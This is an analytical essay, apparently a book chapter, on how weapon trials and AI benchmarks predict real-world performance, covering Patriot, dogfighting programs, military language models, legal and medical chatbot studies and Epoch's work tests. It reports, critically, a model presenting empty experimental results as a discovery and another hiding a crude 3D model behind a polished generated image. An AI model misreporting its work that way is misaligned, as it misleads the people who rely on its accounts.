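Armed forces can seldom check a weapon in ordinary use, as Waymo could check its cars on millions of trips. Wars are rare, the enemy chooses much of what happens in them, and a weapon may go to war having been tested only against targets that its own side supplied. Even afterwards, it can be hard to find out how well the weapon performed. Both problems affected the American Patriot missile system, which was used in the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

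### Patriot against the Scuds

The US Army developed Patriot to shoot down aircraft. In the 1980s it added a defence against short-range missiles, first with new software and then with a version called PAC-2, which had a new warhead and a faster fuse. A PAC-2 interceptor explodes near its target and sprays it with metal pellets. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) reports that the Army described its engineering tests against missile targets as completely successful.

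Patriot's tests before the 1991 Gulf War prepared it for slower missiles than the ones Iraq fired. *Patriot PAC-2 Development and Deployment in the Gulf War* (Sherman, 2003) describes how engineers designed the PAC-2 version to stop two Soviet missiles that flew at about 1.6 to 1.8 kilometres a second. Iraq's modified Scud reached 2.0 to 2.2 kilometres a second. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army had three PAC-2 missiles and had not finished its operational tests, which are meant to resemble combat.

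The Iraqis had made the Scud longer and its warhead lighter, and it typically broke up as it fell. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) describes warheads spiralling down ahead of a stream of debris. *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1992) found that at least 45% of the 158 Patriot launches were against debris or false targets.

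During the Gulf War, officials claimed near-perfect results for the Patriot missile, whose crews engaged about 44 Scuds. The official success rate fell as people looked more closely at the evidence. The lowest figure below comes from *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a review by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

| Assessment | Success rate | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official claims during the war | Up to 100% | Scuds destroyed |
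| Army, March 1991 | 96% | Overall success |
| Army, May 1991 | 69% | Overall success |
| Army, April 1992 | 59% | Warheads destroyed, weakened or diverted |
| Army, April 1992, high-confidence cases | 25% | Warheads destroyed |
| GAO, September 1992 | 9% | Warheads destroyed, on strong evidence |

The first claims of Patriot's success relied on poor evidence. Its computer recorded a probable kill if the interceptor exploded where the target should have been, but the fuse could go off at up to six times the maximum distance at which a kill was likely. The Army also treated a lack of damage on the ground as a sign of success. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer inspected the sites of about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later, and by then the craters had often been filled in.

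Theodore Postol and George Lewis, two scientists at MIT, turned to television footage instead. Video frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, and a Scud falling at 2 kilometres a second covers nearly 70 metres in that time. For each interception they took the first frame that showed the Patriot's explosion and measured its distance from the Scud. They expressed this as N, a multiple of the distance d that the Scud moved between frames. The true miss distance was then at least

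(N − 1) × d

They subtracted one from N because the Patriot might have exploded just after the previous frame, when the Scud was further back. They counted a clear miss only if N was 3 or more, which meant a gap of over 130 metres at that speed. The Patriot's pellets were likely to destroy a warhead only within 5 to 10 metres.

Postol and Lewis scored 27 to 29 engagements and found no destroyed warheads. Peter Zimmerman, a defence analyst, objected that video always makes a Patriot seem to explode too late. Video can do this, but by one frame at most, and the formula allows for that. Experts consulted for a separate GAO review (1992) called the footage unreliable because it lacked depth and had poor picture quality. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, two of whom worked for Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, argued that the criteria made a verdict of failure almost certain.

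Sullivan and colleagues rejected most of the technical objections, although one of the six doubted whether the bright object in the footage was always the warhead. They also noted that the Army's 59% success rate implied 18 failures, while Postol and Lewis counted at least 26, even with every engagement they couldn't score treated as a success. Nobody can give an exact success rate, but the evidence for most of the claimed successes was weak.

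GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces another failure to a software error, unrelated to the Scud's speed, that made tracking less accurate the longer the computer ran. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, a battery had been running for more than 100 hours when its radar searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud. The battery did not fire, and the Scud hit a barracks. A short trial could easily have missed the error, but two weeks before the attack the Army had received Israeli data that pointed to a loss of accuracy.

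### Patriot and allied aircraft

Patriot did much better against missiles in 2003. Its crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that the newest interceptor, PAC-3, had hit 10 of 11 targets in development tests but fewer than half in operational tests. The combat results don't disprove the results of those harder tests, because crews relied mostly on the older PAC-2 and the Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and stayed in one piece.

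But Patriot also shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights) in the 30 days of the war, so the loss rate was about one in 20,000. A trial with a few hundred friendly flights would probably have had no such losses. But because there were so few enemy missiles, two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) were these mistakes.

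Patriot's operators worked largely in automatic mode and had learned to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the board judged it a poor match for skies with many friendly aircraft. The board also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very badly. It had done the same in many training exercises, so the trials had predicted this failure, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

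The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several of these weaknesses combined. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The software's criteria covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq had. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification method, and much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

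John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, wasn't surprised. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls that the automatic mode came from an earlier system for fighting a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly would be flying. His team's early studies found it too brittle for use against aircraft, and the Army advised against using it when it first fielded Patriot. In 1991, Scuds arrived too fast for people to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic, and the apparent success convinced the Army that it could rely on that mode. In effect, the Army treated a disputed result against missiles as evidence of how the mode would perform with many aircraft in the sky.

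After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept launchers on standby so that the automatic mode couldn't fire without further review. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries under his command were still in automatic mode, so one fired at once and destroyed the F-18. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames the 2003 losses on a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote Patriot's software. That fits the F-18 case well, since the software's response to the order was not what the officer intended.

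### From a simulated dogfight to a real aircraft

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger. It won all five rounds, as Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports, and Banger never fired a shot.

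The simulator gave the program several advantages:

- It had perfect information, according to C4ISRNET. A real aircraft has to work out where its opponent is from sensors that can be wrong or lose sight of it.
- It could aim its guns more accurately at high speed than the pilot could. Some of that advantage might survive in a real jet, but only if the sensors and controls were good enough.
- Losing cost nothing. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes the program's strategy as hyper-aggressive. Against other programs, it scored 213 kills and died 16 times. An air force would think hard before accepting such losses.
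- Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick, so he couldn't feel the aircraft move. (He was also spared the physical strain of tight turns.)

Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, told Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. But the event was also a demonstration. Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted it, says it was meant to build trust in autonomous systems.

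DARPA and the Air Force then ran a more informative test, putting AI programs in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16 with people aboard who could take over. According to Fortune (2024), the programs trained in a simulator and then flew the jet, and engineers fed the flight data back into the simulator for more training. Each round of flights could therefore expose errors in the simulator before anyone relied on it.

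In September 2023 the X-62A flew a mock dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* (2024) reports that the military called the test a success but didn't disclose who won. The flight is good evidence that software trained largely in simulation can control a real fighter in close manoeuvres, but not that the 5–0 result would hold in the air, much less in a battle with long-range missiles, jamming and several aircraft on each side.

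Pilots also have to be willing to use such software. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. Patriot's crews had made the opposite mistake. Neither problem would appear in a contest between programs.

### A targeting program that saw from the wrong angle

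Sometimes a small change in conditions makes a system much less accurate. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program that recognised missiles in sensor data. It had done well on data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes him as saying that the program was now right perhaps 25% of the time.

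The program's confidence was still about 90%. Simpson found this more worrying than the errors, because a program whose confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong can leave the difficult cases to people, as Watson did by staying silent in the quiz. Suppose an operator acts only when the program is at least 90% confident. If the stated confidence is accurate, at least nine out of ten of those decisions will be right. In the new conditions, three quarters of the answers that met the same threshold could be wrong.

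Simpson blamed the training data and thought the Air Force should keep working on automatic recognition. More varied data would probably have helped, but it is harder to get than for driverless cars, because few people can photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle, as engineers can with pedestrians. Researchers therefore increasingly generate artificial images from real ones, and then have to check that a program trained on them also works on real targets.

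The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from Simpson's account which change made the program perform worse. He gave rough figures in a talk and didn't give the number of images. The Air Force found the weakness in a test, before anybody used the program to choose a target. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", which wrongly suggests that it failed in the field.

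### Language models in the armed forces

Large language models came to the armed forces from general office work and coding, whereas Patriot and the dogfighting program were built for war. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, to develop AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) for various military missions. That December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform offering the Pentagon's roughly three million military and civilian staff a version of Google's Gemini. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon included agents for work ranging from campaign planning to strikes, and called for new commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release.

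These documents authorised a very wide range of uses but gave no error rates for any of them. A model that drafts emails well may also summarise intelligence reports well, since both tasks involve reading and writing English. But intelligence reports may be incomplete or deliberately misleading, and a commander may act on the summary without seeing the originals.

In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools took about eight seconds to write ten plans for attacking a set of targets, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write three. The tools were about 400 times faster per plan, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that some of their plans wouldn't have worked. If an officer needed five minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 50 minutes and remove most of the speed advantage. The tools would still offer more options,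 which might justify the time spent checking.

Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force office responsible for battle networks, favours narrow uses for this reason. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can then still tell roughly what a correct answer should look like. This approach is sensible, but it works less well as the number of outputs grows. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes an Air Force ambition to hit 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

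In 2026 American forces used AI to help select thousands of targets in Iran, and they were probably responsible for a strike on a school in the town of Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school, and points to ageing databases. It also cites a warning that human review of such decisions was underfunded. A model can work exactly as it did in a trial and still help people attack the wrong building if its records are wrong, so the strike is not clear evidence that an AI model misjudged a target. Some targeting experts hope more AI would help, for example by comparing target lists with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to check.

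The public found out when Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, but it doesn't know how often language models make mistakes on classified material, how often staff catch them, or what results a model must achieve before a unit may use it for a given task. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew a model's weaknesses could exploit them. But it hides good results as well as bad ones, so outsiders can infer very little about how well a model works from the fact that the military uses it.

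### Is early fielding a way to learn?

Military leaders have a serious argument for not waiting until tests are finished, since no test range can reproduce a war and an enemy may strike in the meantime. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon accepts the risks of imperfect systems because it considers moving too slowly more dangerous. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* argues that the Air Force will gain more by spreading AI tools throughout the force than from isolated breakthroughs, and people can't discover everyday uses for a tool they don't have.

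If the Army had finished testing the Patriot PAC-2 before sending it to the Gulf, Israel would have had no defence against Scuds. Sherman credits Patriot with helping to keep Israel out of the war. Israel's entry might have split the coalition. Patriot could have helped in this way even if it hit almost nothing, as long as people believed it worked. But the House Committee on Government Operations warned that soldiers in a later war might depend on protection that wasn't there.

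Combat also provided information, which Raytheon's engineers used to change the software during the war so that it could cope with debris and radar interference. Sullivan and colleagues argue that modern weapons are often impossible to test under realistic wartime conditions, so armies should treat a weapon's first use in combat as an extension of testing. They recommend sending technical staff whose only job is to collect and study data.

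In 1991 the Army's Patriot crews didn't routinely use data recorders, apparently because the Army feared they would cause malfunctions. Afterwards the Army's own Patriot office scored the results with help from the manufacturer, Raytheon, and both had a great deal to lose from a bad score. The Army then drew the wrong lesson about automatic mode and didn't correct it for 12 years. Without good records or independent judges, the experience gained from fielding Patriot early made the Army overconfident.

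Learning in use also requires time to correct mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* describes a flight of F-22 fighters that lost their navigation computers and much of their communications. The weather was clear, so the pilots followed refuelling aircraft back to Hawaii, and engineers fixed the software within 48 hours. A missile defence has to work in the first few minutes it is needed, which leaves no time to fix the software.

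Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends certification before the military awards a contract, because the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. That claim is a little too strong, since engineers changed Patriot's software during a war. But the feature that mattered most in 2003, an automatic mode that gave operators few chances to intervene, existed before Patriot entered service.

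Trials with ordinary soldiers can reveal a weapon's faults before combat does. In 1983 the Patriot missile system did so badly in one that the Army's test agency stopped it early, and the Army postponed full production indefinitely. Raytheon, which got about a fifth of its revenue from Patriot, overhauled its quality control, added sensors that made faults easier to find and rewrote the manuals. Patriot passed a new test in the summer of 1984, working more than 90% of the time. The delay lasted less than a year.

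The case for early fielding is therefore strongest when people can notice and undo mistakes. A clerk can correct a badly drafted email and report the fault, and thousands of clerks will soon find out what a language model is good for. But they would learn little about how the same model performs when it helps to choose a target. The X-62A flights are a better precedent for that use, because engineers collected data from a real aircraft while a person aboard could still take over.

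## What do exam and benchmark scores say about language models at work?

The armed forces took their language models from the general market, where much of the confidence in such models rests on exams and benchmarks. Inferring job performance from a score is more tempting with these models than it was with Watson, whose quiz system and cancer product shared little more than a name. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, which its makers adjust during training. The same weights can answer a bar-exam question and draft a contract, so the object, one of the five parts that describe a setting, hardly seems to change.

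The other four parts usually do change, though. A score is also weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Someone who passes a bar exam has normally spent years at law school. Examiners don't test whether candidates cite invented court cases, because hardly any human candidate would, but a language model can pass the same exam and still do so.

### Galactica

On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other texts. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) reported in *Galactica* that the model scored 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, against 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3, and set records on two collections of medical questions. They presented it as a new interface for science, and a public website offered it to the public for summarising research and writing encyclopaedia articles.

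Meta took the website down two days later. *Why Meta's latest large language model survived only three days online* (Heaven, 2022) reports that scientists had found the model making up papers and crediting them to real researchers. It also produced a confidently worded article on the history of bears in space. Michael Black, who directs a Max Planck institute in Germany, asked the model about subjects he knew and said the results were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative".

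Galactica's scores came from short questions with one answer each, whereas an encyclopaedia article makes dozens of claims. Suppose a model gets each claim right 95% of the time, which is far better than Galactica did on equations, and that its errors are independent. An article with 40 claims is then free of errors with a probability of

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

So about seven articles in eight would contain a mistake. Meta warned on its website that the model could make things up, but people who need an article on a subject are usually the least able to spot false sentences in it.

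### GPT-4's place among the lawyers

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. The score was well above the pass mark, and OpenAI put it at around the top 10% of test takers. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and two colleagues describe how they tested the model. Two of the four worked for Casetext, which launched a legal assistant built on GPT-4 that same month.

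Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, examined which test takers GPT-4 had been compared with. Its 90th-percentile ranking seems to be based on people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed the previous July and were trying again, and they score much lower than the July candidates. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups.

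| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | – |
| July candidates in Illinois | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but doubted the essay score, because the graders hadn't followed the official marking procedure.

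GPT-4 still passed, and current models are far better. But a client deciding whether to trust the model with legal work would want to compare it with practising lawyers. The last row is the closest to that comparison, and GPT-4 was average overall and poor on the essays, the part of the exam most like a lawyer's job.

Even a correct percentile may not predict how well a model performs at work, for three reasons. The model may have seen the questions during training. The questions may be tidier than the work. And at work, a person often has to ask the model the question and use its answer.

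### Questions the model has seen before

*Contamination* means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. A contaminated score partly measures memory, which doesn't help with a client's new problem. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) reports that on Codeforces, a programming contest website, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems published before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a very small sample, but it is hard to think of an explanation other than contamination.

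GDPval is a public benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write training data and tests for AI developers, extended it with new tasks and published scores on both versions. Grok 4.6 fell from 86.0% on the original to 61.8% on the extended version, and Claude Opus 5 fell from 85.6% to 62.9%. Claude Fable 5 fell less, from 78.6% to 65.3%, so it went from the lowest score of the three to the highest. Contamination or training aimed at the public tasks could explain these results. But the new tasks may also be harder, and Mercor has an interest in showing that developers need new tasks.

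Testing a model on a new version of a familiar task can help separate memory from skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game almost ten years old, and then its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, but a model that had only memorised the old game would have done badly at the new one.

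### Legal research tools

Some vendors sell legal research tools that look things up in a trusted database. One of them, LexisNexis, advertised linked citations that were "100% hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues tested such tools in 2024 and published the final version of their study in 2025.

The researchers wrote 202 legal questions and fixed their method in advance. Some questions were general research, while others depended on a particular court or date, asked for a simple fact, or contained a false assumption. They put the questions to three commercial tools and, for comparison, to GPT-4 without a database. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or had no sources.

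| System | Accurate | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 17% |
| GPT-4 alone | 49% | 43% |

The database clearly helped, since all three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did. It couldn't eliminate hallucinations, because a tool can still cite a real case that doesn't support its answer. Lexis+ AI, for example, presented a standard for judging abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. The case existed and the link worked, so the advertisement was arguably true, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would have misstated the law. Ask Practical Law AI kept its hallucination rate down partly by giving incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

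Thomson Reuters, which sells the other two tools, replied that its own tests of the Westlaw product had found about 90% accuracy on questions like those customers ask. Both results could be right. Magesh and colleagues had included trick questions, such as why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case where she had joined the majority, and lawyers presumably ask few questions like that. The 33% therefore doesn't estimate how often the tool goes wrong in a law firm. But outsiders could inspect only the researchers' questions, not the company's. Thomson Reuters had also refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool until they published a first version of the study without it.

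A later trial had better results. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with a database tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and made them faster on most tasks. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those working without AI, while those using o1-preview produced more. The better results may be partly because students could check the output before handing in their work.

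### Medical advice and the person asking

Checking is harder for someone who doesn't know the subject. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be causing the symptoms.

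Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in Britain imagined themselves in one or two of these scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly internet searches. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it succeeded in a little under half of cases.

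In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the model had the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users first gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of them added more symptoms later. The models' advice was also inconsistent. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

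Users then dropped about half of the relevant conditions that came up. Part of the reason is that the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were relevant, and people without medical training had no good way to choose between them.

Because the doctors had written new scenarios, contamination can't explain the difference between models alone and models with users. Nor can the models' medical knowledge, which was the same in both. Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted the result. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models usually scored above the human pass mark of 60%. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while its users got that scenario right less than 20% of the time. Using another language model to simulate the users didn't predict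 the result either. The simulated patients found a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have made less effort than a frightened patient would. The models are also obsolete. Newer ones would surely do better alone, and they may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but someone has to test that with real users. For doctors, at least, how the doctor and the model work together seems to matter a great deal. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. For *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) designed a version of GPT to compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's and discuss the differences. Doctors scored 82% to 85% with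 it, depending on whether the model's opinion came before or after their own, and 75% with ordinary reference sources.

### Tidy questions and untidy work

An exam question normally contains every fact the candidate needs, and somebody has already decided what counts as a right answer. At work, people have to find the facts and often have to decide what the question is. Epoch AI gave models its own staff's tasks to test them on that kind of work without a human user.

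In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, which included designing charts, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart report that each model got its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no help. The graders used the standards they apply to colleagues.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, yet the two are almost level at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single number. OpenAI had presented GPT-6.2 Astra as "A new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

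An average score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that work at that level from a human colleague would go back for revision, and that the models may have been passing the easier parts of each task. In October, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty results as an important discovery about the models. An ordinary benchmark question would not have revealed this mistake, because the person who writes the question also sets up the experiment.

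Two models can tie on an index and differ at work partly because the index averages over different skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points lower on software engineering. Separate scores for each ability may therefore predict performance at a particular job better than one total does.

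The 17-point gap is only rough evidence, because with 11 tasks and one attempt at each, scoring 20% instead of 80% on a single task would lower a model's average by about five points. Other tests of professional work also rank the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, though it too describes the model as weak at software engineering. Epoch's result is good evidence about work at Epoch, but a bank might learn more from the finance tasks in GDPx.

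Scores fall further as the material gets messier. The AA-Briefcase benchmark gives models projects that would take weeks, with the relevant facts scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Many human projects would also fail such a strict standard, but on 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

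### Being right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single attempt. An office that processes thousands of invoices also needs to know whether the model will handle them consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions that are meant to be easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

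Every model answered every question six times. If it was right c times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. One wrong answer in six reduces this to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

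The best five of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts (91.2% against 97.8%) but 29 points behind on whole families (63.0% against 92.4%).

If errors were random, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would give 16 right answers in a row only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions, which it got wrong almost every time. Allowing it four attempts at each question, and counting any success, raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so running the model again is a poor way to catch its errors.

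Testing a model on a similar case doesn't help much either. Among the best 12 models, in most of the four-question families with any failure, the failures were all on one question, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times. A manager who tries a model on three invoices and finds no mistakes may still find one on the fourth.

The models would be more reliable in most offices than these results suggest. The researchers included only questions that at least one of a panel of older models got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes about images. The best nine models got 83% to 97% of the text-only families completely right. People working with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed those that more than one person in four got wrong. The best models scored higher than that on single attempts.

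However, people and models find different things hard. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found counting objects easy, but it was among the models' weakest areas. Questions that all four human testers solved were no easier for the models than questions that one tester missed. The pattern Dreyfuss and Raux found in ChatGPT 3.5 has therefore persisted through several generations of models. A supervisor who checks only the parts of a job a person would find hard will miss many of a model's mistakes.

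GPT-6.2 Astra came first in this test and Fable 5.2 came ninth, partly because Fable declined to answer a few harmless questions. But Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra on Epoch's office tasks. Consistency on simple questions is worth measuring, but it didn't predict which model would write the better research report.

### Where high scores did predict useful work

Benchmarks have been a better guide to whether models are improving than to how well a model will do a given job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks based on paid work. They expect models to become more useful as scores rise, but warn that a high score doesn't mean a model can take over a whole profession, because the benchmark tasks are so well defined and self-contained.

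One of the three, the Remote Labor Index, consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best system's share of acceptable results rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, while models also improved on ordinary benchmarks. Benchmark scores were a correct sign that models would get better at freelance work, but anyone who took a score of 80% on some exam to mean that models could do 80% of the projects greatly overestimated them.

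The judges have to look closely. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows a bathroom design by GPT-5.5 that included a handsome picture of the finished room. GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who saw only the picture, as in a demonstration, would not have known about these flaws.

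Benchmarks are also more often accurate for broad rankings than for fine ones. In Epoch's October test, the leading commercial models, which score highest on its index, did better than models whose weights anyone can download. The downloadable models struggled even with well-defined tasks. The index failed to separate two nearly level models, which is harder to do.

High scores have carried over best to coding and data analysis, where the work often looks like the test. A programmer can state what a function should do and then run it to check, much as a benchmark does. Hong found that two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong and colleagues had earlier dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making, after trying the model on its own charts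 and judging the results as it would an employee's work.

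## When has AI capability carried over to a new domain?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. DeepMind started work on predicting the shapes of proteins almost as soon as the team got home. By 2020 many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, so the Go match did have some relevance to biology.

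A success elsewhere is evidence whenever systems that can do the new job are more likely to have had that success than systems that can't. Suppose a manager thinks a system has one chance in ten of being able to do a job. Of the systems that can do it, 90% would pass a certain demonstration, and so would 30% of those that can't. If the system passes, the chance that it can do the job rises to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

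That is a large increase and may well justify paying for a trial, although the system probably still can't do the job. The size of the increase depends on what the two tasks share.

### From Go to chess and shogi

AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a more general version, AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

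AlphaZero has a neural network f that takes a position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p gives a probability for each possible move, and v is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program searches many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried. After each game, training adjusts the network so that v is closer to the actual result and p is closer to the moves the search selected. The improved network then plays more games.

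Nothing in this procedure is specific to Go. Silver and colleagues removed two tricks that relied on the symmetry of the Go board, allowed for draws, and used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games. They gave each version only the rules of its game, then ran 100-game matches against strong programs.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
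| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
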